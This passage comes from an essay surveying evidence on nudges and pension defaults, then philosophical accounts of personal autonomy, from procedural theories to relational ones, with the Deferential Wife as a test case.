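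DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the problem of unpublished failures by collecting every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test such changes for governments. Across these 126 trials, with 23 million participants, nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, roughly from 17.5 to 19 per cent. In trials from academic journals, the average rise was 8.7 points, roughly from 26 to 35 per cent.

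They attributed about 70 per cent of the difference to selective publication, which small samples make worse. Suppose a nudge raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points, from 17.5 per cent, and a researcher tests it on 200 people and compares them with another 200. Chance variation in a trial this small is so large that the result will be statistically significant only if the measured rise is at least about 7.4 points. If journals print only significant successes, every printed estimate will be more than five times the true effect. With 20,000 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.7 points, and the trial will usually detect the true effect.

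Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudge tested. The two teams also studied largely different things, since only 7 per cent of the trials in DellaVigna and Linos's data met Mertens and colleagues' criteria, which excluded trials that combined several techniques. For a government planning a letter or a reminder, 1.4 percentage points is the better guide. An effect of that size is still worth having when the letter goes to a million people, because 14,000 more of them would act. DellaVigna and Linos found that nudge practitioners predicted the nudge units' results almost perfectly, while most other forecasters guessed too high.

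### Do nudges distract from changing the rules?

*Scaling Nudges* (2025) reports that early successes led hundreds of organisations to take up behavioural science, before results at scale turned out smaller than expected. The psychologist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein raised another concern in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). They argued that behavioural scientists, themselves included, had too often treated social problems as failings of individuals to be corrected within existing rules. In their view, focusing on how people choose draws effort and political support away from changing the rules and incentives, which suits companies that profit from the existing ones.

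Pensions give this argument some support. If people withdraw their savings whenever they change jobs, a better enrolment form will not help much. Choi and colleagues suggest making it harder to withdraw money saved in earlier jobs, which would be a change to the rules.

But legislators can also use rules to set defaults. American law now requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol employees automatically. In Britain, the minimum default pension contribution rose from 2 to 5 to 8 per cent of income without a significant increase in the number of people opting out. The employer contribution that people lost by opting out also rose, from 1 to 3 per cent, so both the default and the financial incentive favoured staying enrolled. Chater and Loewenstein's argument is stronger when a government offers a nudge instead of an effective rule. The small average effects of nudges do not show how often that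 happens, because a weak policy need not displace a stronger one.

### Decisions and lasting wants

Pension defaults mostly fail Bowles's test for changed preferences, which is whether people act differently outside the institution. Employees who start outside the plan tend to join later, which suggests that many of them wanted to save all along. Those the firm enrolls automatically often spend part of the money once they leave the firm. In both cases, the default had more effect on when and how people saved than on how much they cared about saving.

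People's existing wants also limit what a nudge can do. Research reviewed in *Emotion Beyond Bias* found that how susceptible people were to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option it favoured. Telling them about the nudge made no difference to its effect, though this does not settle whether the nudge wrongs them. A setting should therefore have the most influence on people who are undecided, or who have decided but not got round to acting.

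A single choice can sometimes create a lasting preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their earlier preferences were weak or uncertain. An employee with no view about pensions who is automatically enrolled in one might therefore come to like saving because she is already doing it. But she would have to notice that she was saving, and automatic enrolment works partly because people do not have to think about it.

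## If preferences come from society, what makes any of them one's own?

An employee who comes to like saving because her firm enrolled her in a pension has a want that the firm helped create. In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith (1958) argued that such wants carry less weight than economists suppose. He was attacking the idea that a rich country should keep producing more goods because people urgently want them. For a person's want to be urgent, he wrote, it must be "original with himself". He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. It would be right to help him find these goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only made them work harder, he might be better off with fewer demons.

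Galbraith thought that production creates wants in two ways. People want what they see their neighbours have, and companies use advertising to make people want their products. Hungry people don't need advertisements to make them want food, so Galbraith took the success of advertising as a sign that the wants it creates are not very urgent. He concluded that economists could no longer assume people are better off when their country produces more, because they may also want more.

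In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1961) replied to Galbraith that people learn nearly all their wants from others. He thought the only innate ones were probably food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools try to give children a taste for them. If learned wants mattered less because they were learned, literature and the rest of culture would matter less too. Hayek also distinguished influencing wants from determining them. Companies compete to persuade people, who also copy their neighbours, so no single company can determine what anyone wants. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if one could.

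Galbraith had anticipated part of this. He allowed that wants with frivolous or even immoral origins may be worth satisfying, and objected only when the process that satisfies a want also creates it. His objection is a good reason to doubt some claims about welfare. If a campaign makes people unhappy with their kitchens and the advertiser then sells them new ones, the sales don't show that anyone is better off than before the campaign. But novelists also create the demand for novels, and their readers may be much better off for it. So the fact that a producer created the want it satisfies is a reason to ask whether the want is worth having, but it doesn't settle the answer.

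Hayek was right on the more general point. If a preference that came from society couldn't be a person's own, hardly any preference would be. Neither the village girl's wish to stay at school nor her wish to leave would be hers, because she owes the first to her teacher and the second to people like her aunt. The two economists were also arguing about how much it matters to satisfy a want, which is different from whether the want is the person's own. The girl may regard a sudden craving for sugar as a nuisance, though it may be as innate as any want, while a love of novels that she learned at school may be central to her life.

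### Endorsing a desire

Since the 1970s, most philosophers of autonomy have held that a preference is autonomous if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way, whatever the preference is for. These views are called procedural accounts, and they differ on what the right way is.

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a second-order one. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire to crave the drug, so that he can understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. Someone who does want a particular desire to move her to act has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

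Frankfurt described three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The first hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The second, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", does not care which of his desires he acts on. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. His will is not free, since he would take the drug whether or not he wanted to act on the craving. But Frankfurt thought he takes it of his own free will, because he has made the craving his own.

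Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted his idea as an account of autonomy. The account has two conditions. A desire must move the person to act, and she must want that desire to move her. If the girl leaves school because she wants to be at home, and she is glad that this wish moves her, she meets both conditions. If she leaves because she fears her aunt's ridicule, and she despises herself for that fear, she fails the second.

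Philosophers usually say that she "identifies" with her wish to be at home. This word is ambiguous, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). If identifying with a desire only means admitting that one has it, an addict who hates his craving can identify with it too. Requiring approval of the desire is too strict, because people have many traits that are plainly theirs but that they don't fully approve of.

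Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also required a person to identify with what motivates her, and added a condition on how she comes to do so, which philosophers call procedural independence. Roughly, nobody may have manipulated or deceived her into identifying with it. If the aunt forged bad exam results, and the girl became glad to leave because she thought she was a poor student, her gladness would not make the wish her own.

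To apply Dworkin's condition, we need to know which influences violate it, and they cannot include every influence on a child. *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a survey of work on autonomy, gives a clue by describing brainwashing as interference with a person's ability to evaluate her own desires critically. A teacher may change a child's wants as much as a brainwasher would, but she can improve this ability while doing so.

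### The history of a desire and the skills behind it

John Christman's test for whether a desire is a person's own concerns how the desire developed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, the person must be competent to reflect, and she must be someone who would not feel alienated from the desire if she reflected critically on how she came to have it. She is alienated from a desire if she judges it negatively or reacts against it emotionally. She doesn't need to have reflected on the desire or to approve of it, so a taste for salted tea that she has never thought about can pass the test.

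In an earlier version, from 1991, Christman asked whether the person had resisted the desire's development, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. The two versions can lead to different conclusions about, for example, a man whose father bullied him into practising the piano and who now loves to play. His love of playing is not authentic by the earlier test, because as a boy he would have resisted if he had seen what his father was doing. It is authentic by the later test as long as remembering those years does not turn him against the piano.

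Marilyn Friedman returned to endorsement but treated it as a matter of degree. When people reflect on a desire, they may commit to it wholeheartedly or half-heartedly, or they may reject it. Friedman considers people autonomous when they act on wants that they have endorsed on reflection and that express what they care about most deeply. This reflection can be quick or even unconscious, and can involve feelings. For example, a girl who feels uneasy each time she pictures her last day at school has already begun to reflect on her wish to leave.

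Diana Meyers placed more emphasis on three skills: finding out what one feels and values (self-discovery), deciding what sort of person to be (self-definition) and acting on that decision (self-direction). In her view, a desire is a person's own if it belongs to the self that emerges as the person uses these skills. Using them keeps changing that self, so Meyers did not think people have a finished "true self" to discover. She also thought that upbringing develops the skills unevenly. In Western countries, girls learn to be sensitive to feelings, which helps with self-discovery but tends to hold back the other two skills. Boys' upbringing tends to develop those two and hold back self-discovery.

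Meyers's account can explain how someone could be good at making everyday decisions but bad at deciding how to live. The girl may decide sensibly which chores to do first, whom to trust and how to handle her aunt, and yet never ask whether she wants a job or a family. Meyers called self-government in everyday decisions episodic and self-government over the course of a life programmatic, and thought that an oppressive upbringing mostly damages the programmatic kind.

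### The regress

The philosopher Gary Watson raised an early objection to Frankfurt. On Frankfurt's view, the girl's wish to be at home is hers because she wants it to move her. But she also acquired this second-order want in the village, so what makes it hers? If it needs the support of a third-order want, the third will need a fourth, and so on without end. If it needs no such support, Frankfurt has to explain why her first-order wish does.

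Frankfurt had already considered the problem in 1971, when he held that a person can end the series by committing herself "decisively" to one of her desires, after which no further question arises for her. Watson objected in 1975 that stopping there is arbitrary unless she has a reason to stop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt later answered that a commitment is decisive when she makes it without reservation, seeing no reason to deliberate further, and that stopping then is hardly arbitrary. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total can sensibly stop checking, although she could check it again.

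This shows that stopping isn't arbitrary, but not that the result is the person's own. Someone who learned faulty arithmetic may get the same wrong total every time. A girl who has learned that school is for other people may also stop deliberating without reservation, because every standard she consults leads to the same answer. This is the Ab Initio Problem again, since she never chose those standards.

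*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two ways of answering the regress. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman rely on the structure of a person's attitudes, while Dworkin, Christman and Alfred Mele rely on the process that produced them. Friedman questioned the hierarchy itself. She saw no reason to assume that higher-order desires represent a truer self, and in 1986 she proposed that desires of different orders should fit together, with no order taking priority. This seems right in some familiar cases. A girl whose family has taught her to be ashamed of ambition may have a second-order desire to lose her ambition, even though it may be more her own than the shame is.

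The philosopher Joel Feinberg removed much of the Ab Initio Problem's force by arguing that people make themselves gradually and never start from nothing. A small child contributes very little to her own character. As she grows she contributes more, always using habits and standards that come partly from other people and partly from her own earlier choices. A girl who accepts a teacher's offer of extra lessons at nine has a little more say in what she wants at ten. Gaining that say doesn't require a first moment at which she chose her standards freely, just as learning to talk doesn't require a first moment at which she could speak.

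If Feinberg is right, a person whose first standards came from others can still come to govern herself. But the process is gradual, and she may spend years shaping herself by standards that harm her, and each year's choices may fix them more firmly. His argument shows how self-government is possible but leaves open how to tell when a person has it.

### The hypnotist

Suppose a hypnotist gives a woman a desire to hand over her savings, a second-order volition to be moved by that desire, and complete confidence in both. She satisfies Frankfurt's conditions, because they concern only her attitudes and how they fit together, but most people would say she is carrying out the hypnotist's plan.

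Frankfurt accepted some surprising consequences of ignoring where a desire came from. He held that if someone deliberately turned another person into an addict, and that person was a willing addict, both could be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. This is plausible if the addict had time to think about his condition and embraced it, but much less plausible if the other person also made him embrace it.

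On Dworkin's account, the desire is not the woman's own because hypnosis violates procedural independence. Christman's test also seems to give the right answer, since most people would recoil from a desire on learning that a hypnotist had put it there. But the hypnotist could also make her feel calm, or even grateful, when she found out. Christman and Mele therefore require the reflection itself to be free of distorting factors or to have a suitable history. Her calm would not count, because it came from the same session as the desire.

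These added conditions need some limit, or every upbringing will count as distortion. The girl's teacher also influenced the standards by which the girl now judges what she was taught. The teacher differs from the hypnotist in at least two ways. The hypnotist bypassed the woman's existing values and her ability to weigh the proposal, whereas a small child has few values to bypass. And a good teacher leaves the child better able to question what she has learned, including what the teacher taught her, while the hypnotist's work lasts only if he prevents such questions. Neither difference depends on what the teacher or the hypnotist wanted people to want, so a procedural account can use both.

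### The student who would not object

In 1991, Paul Benson described a case in which the influence comes from society rather than a hypnotist. An eighteen-year-old college student does very well in her courses, has many friends and leads an active life. Yet she regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look", and she spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, her make-up and the shape of her body. She has absorbed the fashion industry's idea that a woman's appearance is part of her worth. Many feminist philosophers think that her desire to change her appearance in these ways is not fully her own.

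Procedural accounts have trouble agreeing with them. The student wants her concern for her looks to move her, as Frankfurt requires, and she may endorse it as part of what she cares about most. Nobody hypnotised her, and her success at college suggests she can think critically. Benson's main target was Christman's historical test. If the student looked back at the magazines, the remarks and the years of comparing herself with other girls, she would probably not object, because they taught her the standard she would judge them by. She might think they had prepared her for life.

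A defender of Christman's test can first question whether the student passes it. People sometimes turn against a desire when they learn who profits from it. Her unhappiness gives her some reason to look at its causes, and Christman counts emotional reactions as well as considered judgments. Many real students may therefore fail the test. But Benson needs only one student whose acceptance would survive the reflection, and it is hard to believe that there are none.

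Meyers has a better reply than most, because doing well in college courses does not show that someone has all the skills of self-definition. She accepted that a person whose life runs smoothly may still need to examine and change it drastically, and she looked for education that would help people do this without telling them what to conclude. Among her examples were two programmes about female genital cutting. One invited women to explore their feelings about their own sexuality, and the other asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but came from other cultures. Something similar might help the student imagine people valuing her on other terms. If she still wanted the treatments after that, Meyers would have more reason to call the desire her own. Meyers also held that these skills depend on self-respect, which the student may lack, but critics have asked whether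 an account that requires self-respect is still neutral about values.

Other defenders accept that the student is autonomous and deny that this is a problem. Someone can govern her own life and still make choices that are bad for her, so a theory that counted only good choices as autonomous would confuse governing oneself with choosing well. Under a content-neutral theory, a woman who wants to spend her life caring for her family can also be as autonomous as one who wants to depend on nobody, and a woman who keeps the religion of her birth can be as autonomous as one who leaves it. Early feminist critics complained that philosophers modelled autonomy on the self-made man, which a content-neutral theory avoids. In *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, a recent defence of this approach, Walsh argues that neutral conditions covering a person's past, present and future can explain what an oppressive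 upbringing does to her without restricting what she may autonomously want.

There is also a political concern that if officials or relatives may declare that a woman's choices are not her own, they may feel entitled to override them. This is a serious danger, but guarding against it does not require saying that the student's desire is fully hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal standing to speak for oneself that most adults have, from autonomy as an ideal that few people may ever reach. Basic autonomy is enough to protect the student from interference, so one can hold that nobody should stop her from going to the hairdresser and also that she falls some way short of the ideal. Friedman similarly holds that people who endorse norms that devalue autonomy can pass the threshold for it, but are less autonomous than people who reject those norms.

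Treating autonomy as a matter of degree helps us decide how to treat the student, but it doesn't explain what she lacks. If what matters is whether she endorses her preferences, she may endorse them as firmly as anyone does.

### JoJo and the capacity to recognise norms

Susan Wolf explained such cases by arguing that a person governs herself only if she can recognise objective moral reasons and act on them. In 1987 she described JoJo, whose father, an evil and sadistic tyrant, raises him to admire and imitate everything the father does. JoJo comes to share his father's values completely. He has the desires he wants to have, and he would endorse them on reflection. Wolf argued that he is nevertheless neither free nor morally responsible, because his childhood has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong.

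Benson's early account was similar but did not require objective morality. It required people to be aware of the norms that apply to what they are doing, to appreciate them, and to use them competently when weighing their options. Philosophers call both versions normative competence. Both require a capacity, so they do not forbid any particular preference. A competent person can recognise that cruelty is wrong and be cruel anyway. JoJo lacks this competence because he could not have seen what was wrong with his father's values, and he would lack it even if he happened to do something kind.

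Competence gives a promising explanation of the student's case. She judges her appearance by one standard and may be unable to see that others apply to her. Benson thought that oppression often has this effect. Oppression can also put women in a worse position than hers, in which they recognize the prevailing norms but those norms belittle them. The better these women apply the norms, the more they harm themselves.

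The difficulty is deciding whose norms count. Wolf answers that objective reason settles this, but many philosophers doubt that there are objective moral reasons. Even if there are, people disagree about them, and whoever applies Wolf's test will use their own moral views to decide who is competent. The test may also replace self-rule with right rule, the confusion that defenders of content-neutrality wanted to avoid. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* partly accepts this replacement, arguing that people can govern themselves only if they have the capacity to govern themselves well.

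Benson drew the norms from the people and institutions in a person's life, such as her friends, family, work and neighbourhood. This avoids the appeal to objective morality, but the student may then count as competent, because the people around her may well share the fashion industry's standards, which she applies expertly. To call her incompetent, Benson has to judge her from some other standpoint, which his account does not supply. He suggested that members of oppressed groups could develop other norms together, for instance in the consciousness-raising groups of the women's movement. That is sensible advice for changing the student's situation, but it leaves open which norms she should answer to before the change.

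Many people would agree that JoJo's upbringing at least partly excuses him, but his cruelty can still be his own. He plans it, enjoys it and is proud of it. Wolf's argument may therefore explain when to blame someone but not when she governs herself. Benson came to think that he had confused the two in his early account, and he revised it.

A more modest requirement is that a person be able to understand standards other than the ones she grew up with, and to change her mind if she finds them better. This would keep what is useful in competence without deciding which norms are correct. JoJo cannot do this, and the hypnotist's victim cannot do it about her savings. The student might be able to, in which case she could keep going to the hairdresser and still govern herself. The requirement also helps somewhat with the girl in the village. Her teacher's encouragement showed her another way to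 live, while remarks like her aunt's, repeated for years, may have made other ways harder to consider. But people rarely think of a new standard on their own. If everyone the girl knows agrees with her aunt, she may have every skill that Meyers lists and still have nothing to compare her aunt's standards with.

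## Does autonomy depend on relationships and circumstances?

A girl who knows nobody who disagrees with her aunt lacks something that isn't obviously a skill or an attitude. Philosophers who hold relational accounts of autonomy treat social relations as central to explaining what she lacks. Most of them are feminists, and they began by criticizing the ideal of the self-made man. If self-government required self-sufficiency, a woman who valued her family ties would have to weaken them to count as autonomous. The philosopher Annette Baier objected that nobody starts out self-sufficient. She called people "second persons" because each of them becomes a person through the care of others. Jennifer Nedelsky added in 1989 that relationships with parents, teachers and friends enable people to be autonomous, and isolation does not.

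These critics wanted to keep the idea of autonomy. Catriona Mackenzie explains why in a chapter of *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), edited by Andrea Veltman and Mark Piper. Women need some control over their lives to escape oppression, so a theory that dropped autonomy would deprive them of a reason to demand that control. Relational theorists also kept what Mackenzie calls normative individualism, the view that the freedom and welfare of individuals limit what a group may claim from them. On this view, a village can't justify keeping a girl at home merely by showing that its way of life depends on girls staying there.

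### Helping autonomy or being part of it

Social relations could matter to autonomy in two ways. On a causally relational account, they help or hinder a person's capacity for autonomy. A teacher who takes a girl's questions seriously may give her the confidence to reflect, which she can keep even after the school closes. On a constitutively relational account, certain relations are part of what autonomy is. Just as a woman cannot be an aunt without a niece or nephew, on these accounts a person cannot be autonomous in the wrong social position, however well she thinks.

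In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) uses an example from Marina Oshana to explain what is distinctive about constitutive accounts. Two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but one of them lives in a society that gives her no way to leave. On a causal account, the two women are equally autonomous, because the example assumes that having no way to leave has not damaged the second woman's ability to reflect. On Oshana's constitutive account, the woman who could leave is more autonomous, even though their minds do not differ.

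If the constitutive account is right, a new divorce law would immediately make the second woman more autonomous, even if she went on living as before. On the causal account, the law might still be a matter of justice, but it would make her more autonomous only if it changed how she thought.

### Self-trust and self-worth

Some relational theorists try to identify what people lose psychologically when they are oppressed. Trudy Govier argued in 1993 that people govern themselves by reflection only if they rely on it, which requires a sense of competence and worth that survives criticism. She drew on the experiences of victims of rape and incest, who tended to blame themselves and to trust their own judgment less afterwards. Such a woman may reason as well as she did before, but if she dismisses each conclusion because it is hers, her reasoning no longer guides what she does.

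Carolyn McLeod (2002) studied self-trust in medical settings. One of her examples is Anna, who is in turmoil after a miscarriage at six weeks. People often tell women in her position that it was a blessing in disguise, or that losing a baby would have been worse. Because others do not treat her grief as grief, Anna comes to feel incompetent even at expressing it. McLeod also required self-trust to be justified, so a patient who wrongly thinks he understands his diagnosis does not become autonomous by being sure of himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes her account as constitutively relational, because its definition includes a fact about the world, namely the person's actual competence. Govier's account is causal, because other people matter in it by building up or destroying self-trust.

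Paul Benson gave the best-known case of this kind in 1994. An excitable, imaginative and passionate woman is prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, regards her as unstable and "hysterical" and treats her that way. She becomes disoriented and loses her sense of her own worth. This resembles gaslighting, in which one person leads another to doubt her own sanity, except that the husband may believe his diagnosis. She believes it too, because the medical establishment supports it. She would not object to how she came to doubt herself, since the evidence looked good. She can still reason, so she could pass many procedural tests of autonomy. Benson argued that she nevertheless lacks autonomy, because she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for her conduct.

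Benson's condition identifies a loss that a test of endorsement or reasoning could miss. But people can also feel competent by the wrong standards. Natalie Stoljar pointed out that the college student in Benson's earlier case may feel competent to answer for herself by the fashion industry's standards. If her autonomy is impaired, lost self-worth may not be the reason.

### Answering to other people

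Andrea Westlund argues that an autonomous person must be ready to answer criticism of the commitments she acts on, though she doesn't have to give them up. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place in their families. One responds to other people's objections, though she finds their arguments unconvincing, and the other is not prepared to. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. Because this condition doesn't limit what anyone may want, Westlund regards her account as content-neutral.

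Westlund calls the account relational because an autonomous person must see herself as someone whom others can ask for reasons. But a person could be ready to give reasons while living alone, so Khader treats the account as one about the person's mind. Westlund's later paper, *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, gives actual other people a larger part, arguing that authority over one's own choices involves powers that work only if others recognise them. Refusing is plausibly one of these powers. If a wife tells the builders not to start and they wait for her husband to confirm it, she has said no but has not stopped them.

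Stoljar's *Answerability* objects that readiness to answer may be enough to make someone morally responsible but not autonomous. This seems right, because a prisoner can explain and defend everything he does and still have almost no say in how he spends the day.

### Power and options

Oshana holds that a person is autonomous only if she has actual power over matters important to her life. She says a feudal serf is not autonomous, even if he has thought hard about his situation and approves of it, because the lord who protects him controls the general and routine aspects of his life. She says the same of a woman under the Taliban who is forbidden to support herself or to travel without a male relative, and who has no say in her daughters' schooling. On Oshana's account, a competent person who has just left prison is autonomous, even if he would rather go back. She is judging people's lives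 as a whole, so a serf might still make some autonomous choices, such as whom to befriend.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. He imagined a woman alone on a desert island with a wild animal that constantly hunts her. She may be resourceful and clear-headed, but every decision she makes has to be about staying alive. Raz also thought that the state should promote sound ideals of life. Stoljar (2017) explains that this commits him to the view that the state should identify and provide at least minimally adequate options.

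The serf would still be under his lord's power if he could choose among ten crops, so a theory of autonomy based only on the number of options may not explain what is wrong with his life. The hunted woman on the island has no lord, so a theory based only on domination will not explain what is wrong with hers.

Mackenzie shares Oshana's intuition that severe constraint damages autonomy, but she thinks Oshana's account is too strong. We can easily find people who clearly govern themselves under severe constraint. Diana Meyers mentions "firebrand, adventure-loving resisters", who flourish when they have norms to oppose. If we say these rebels won't be autonomous until the regime falls, we need another word for the self-government they already have.

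Mackenzie therefore divides autonomy into three dimensions. Self-determination is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out important choices. Self-governance is having the skills to make choices that fit one's values and sense of who one is. Self-authorization is regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. A rebel in prison may have a lot of self-governance but very little self-determination, while the physician's wife has lost much of her self-authorization. People can have each of these to different degrees, and in some parts of life but not others. The dimensions also affect one another, as when a woman whom the law treats as a child may come to think of herself as one.

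### The Deferential Wife

Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife has become a standard test case for these theories. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants to see and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She willingly moves to another city for his job and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. He does not defer to her on other matters in return. She tends not to form interests and values of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his.

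Whether the Deferential Wife is autonomous may also depend on her circumstances. Suppose two Deferential Wives have the same attitudes, but one has savings, a profession and the right to divorce, and the other has none of these. The table applies each theory to both women.

| Theorist and question | Wife who could leave | Wife who could not |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does she wholeheartedly identify with her deference? | Autonomous | Autonomous |
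| Friedman: has she endorsed it on reflection, as part of what she cares about most? | If so, autonomous to a limited degree | The same, but her endorsement is less reliable evidence of what she cares about |
| Hill: does she treat herself as a moral equal? | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Govier, McLeod and Benson: does she have enough self-trust or self-worth? | Probably not autonomous | Probably not autonomous |
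| Westlund: does she hold herself answerable to criticism? | Almost certainly not autonomous | Almost certainly not autonomous |
| Oshana: does she have actual power over important matters? | Not autonomous while her husband directs her life | Not autonomous |
| Raz: does she have adequate options? | She has the options but makes few of the decisions | Not autonomous |
| Mackenzie: how does she do on each dimension? | Substantial self-determination, little self-authorization | Little of either |

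Frankfurt and Hill disagree about both women because Hill judges the attitude itself, while Frankfurt asks only whether each woman identifies with it. Susan Babbitt agrees with Hill that the wife is not autonomous, and argued that better information would not help her. Even with all the facts and perfect reasoning, the wife would still choose to defer, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is. Babbitt thinks she would need something more like a conversion. A common objection to both Hill's and Babbitt's arguments is that they confuse governing oneself with choosing rightly.

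The verdicts in the middle of the table depend on details of the wife's psychology. If a friend asks why she wants to move, Hill's wife can say only that her husband wants to, so the reasons she gives are his. Another wife might behave the same way but believe that women ought to defer, and defend this view skilfully against challenges. She could pass Westlund's test, and perhaps Benson's.

Oshana's verdict on the wife who could leave is the hardest to defend. She writes that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "because she *is* subservient", not because she wants to be. But if this wife could end the arrangement whenever she liked, her husband's power depends on her consent in a way that the lord's power over the serf does not. Oshana can answer that he still runs her life. Friedman allows that someone may knowingly accept less autonomy in future for the sake of something she cares about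 more. A wife with values of her own could therefore choose deference autonomously and then live with little autonomy. Hill's Deferential Wife is a less likely example because she has so few values of her own.

### Whose ideal of life?

John Christman accused Oshana of perfectionism, meaning that her account builds in a particular ideal of how people should live. He argued that, on her view, personal autonomy is possible only in an egalitarian society. A woman might join a strict religious order after years of thought, knowing the alternatives, and be willing to make the same choice again. Christman would say that she governs herself, since she is competent to reflect and is not alienated from her values. Oshana would have to say that she does not, however well she explains her choice, because her superiors control her daily life. Oshana can then seem to be presenting a disagreement with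 the woman's values as a fact about her autonomy. This also has political consequences, because if only those who live as equals can speak for themselves, the views of people who reject equality are ruled out before anyone considers their reasons.

Oshana can reply that she does not object to the woman's values. The released prisoner in her example is autonomous even though he wants to go back to prison, so what people want does not determine whether they are autonomous. Her claim is about who holds power, and the woman's superiors do hold it. Christman would guarantee basic rights and capabilities as a matter of justice, partly because they make autonomy possible. The two could therefore support many of the same laws. They disagree about whether someone without these guarantees is less self-governing or has only suffered an injustice.

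Other theorists accept some perfectionism. Stoljar argues that a state can promote an ideal of life and still respect its citizens, because respect depends on the process the state uses. In *Defending Relational Autonomy*, Humphries (2025) argues that Oshana's account and a similar one by Rebekah Johnston can withstand the charges of perfectionism and paternalism.

Uma Narayan warned against treating women in restrictive cultures as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". She described the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion at home and wear veils in public. They know that these practices limit their education and movement and make them dependent on men, but they also value the modesty that the practices signify and the standing they gain among other Muslim women. Khader adds that some of the income they rely on comes from a shrine whose appeal depends on their visible purity.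 A reformer who closed the shrine to free them would make them poorer, and they understand this better than the reformer does. Narayan proposed that a choice is autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment or outright coercion.

That low threshold suits a court deciding whether to override someone's decision. But it leaves out too much to be a complete theory, because prejudice can erode a person's trust in her own judgment without coercing her or making her ill. Narayan's example refutes the inference that a woman with poor options cannot think clearly, but Oshana doesn't make that inference. The Pirzadi women may be shrewd bargainers even though they have very little bargaining power.

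In *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, Herr asks whether Oshana's and Westlund's theories can make sense of the agency of women in Egypt's Women's Mosque Movement, who hold nonliberal religious values and work hard to live by them every day. Unlike the Deferential Wife, these women have firm commitments of their own and are willing to defend them, so Westlund's account should count many of them as autonomous. On Oshana's account, their autonomy depends on how much control they have over their lives, including what would happen if they changed their minds.

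### Does a lack of autonomy invite interference?

Serene Khader argues that accounts such as Oshana's would worsen the position of oppressed people. In liberal theories, respect for a person's autonomy is the usual reason not to override her decisions for her own good. But if autonomy consists partly in having good social conditions, oppressed people have less of it by definition. They would then have a weaker claim to run their own lives than the people who dominate them, as a serf would compared with his lord.

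The problem gets worse if opportunities are part of autonomy. Forcing unwanted opportunities on a woman could then count as increasing her autonomy. If she protested that she had lost a way of life she cared about, the reformer could reply that her new options made up for it. Causal accounts are less open to this objection because they treat whether oppression has damaged someone's capacity to reflect as a question of fact about her.

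Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, had reached a similar conclusion. The concept of autonomy is used partly to identify who should be protected from hard paternalism, which Khader describes as attaching high costs to what a person has chosen. Holroyd argued that an account of autonomy cannot identify these people if it makes any social relations a necessary condition.

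There is some evidence that people draw the conclusion Khader fears. She quotes the editors of a 2018 collection on autonomy, who report that some readers of relational theories infer that women's "bad" choices deserve no respect. Oshana herself has written that preserving a competent person's autonomy sometimes requires strong paternalistic intervention. Overriding women's wishes can also do serious harm. According to an essay in The Philosopher, development projects that ignored what poor women wanted have increased their workloads, economic vulnerability and exposure to violence.

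Khader also objects to treating these accounts as guides to how an oppressed person should live. In her example, Lydia is a lawyer and a woman of colour whose profession expects her to straighten her hair, keep a certain figure and be unfailingly agreeable. Complying helps her career but may reinforce the expectation. Neither kind of account gives her good advice. If living autonomously means using whatever opportunities bring success in her circumstances, she should comply, which helps to keep her subordinate. If it means acting as people do in an equal society, she should ignore the expectation, which harms her career. Oshana could reply that she is describing a condition Lydia lacks, just as a doctor who diagnoses a broken leg is not telling the patient to walk normally. Khader would answer that feminists also need an ideal to guide them. They do, but a different theory could provide it.

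### Judging autonomy and having a right to interfere

The main reply to the charge of paternalism is that judging someone to lack autonomy does not give anyone a right to interfere with her. Oshana says that oppressed people are deprived by their social conditions, not by a concept of autonomy. Stoljar and others deny that such a judgment is disrespectful in itself. Defenders of constitutive accounts have also looked for grounds other than autonomy for protecting people from coercion. Mackenzie appeals to rationality, Stoljar to the avoidance of harm, and Oshana sometimes to negative freedom, meaning freedom from interference. A rational serf could then tell officials to leave him alone even though his lord controls most of his life.

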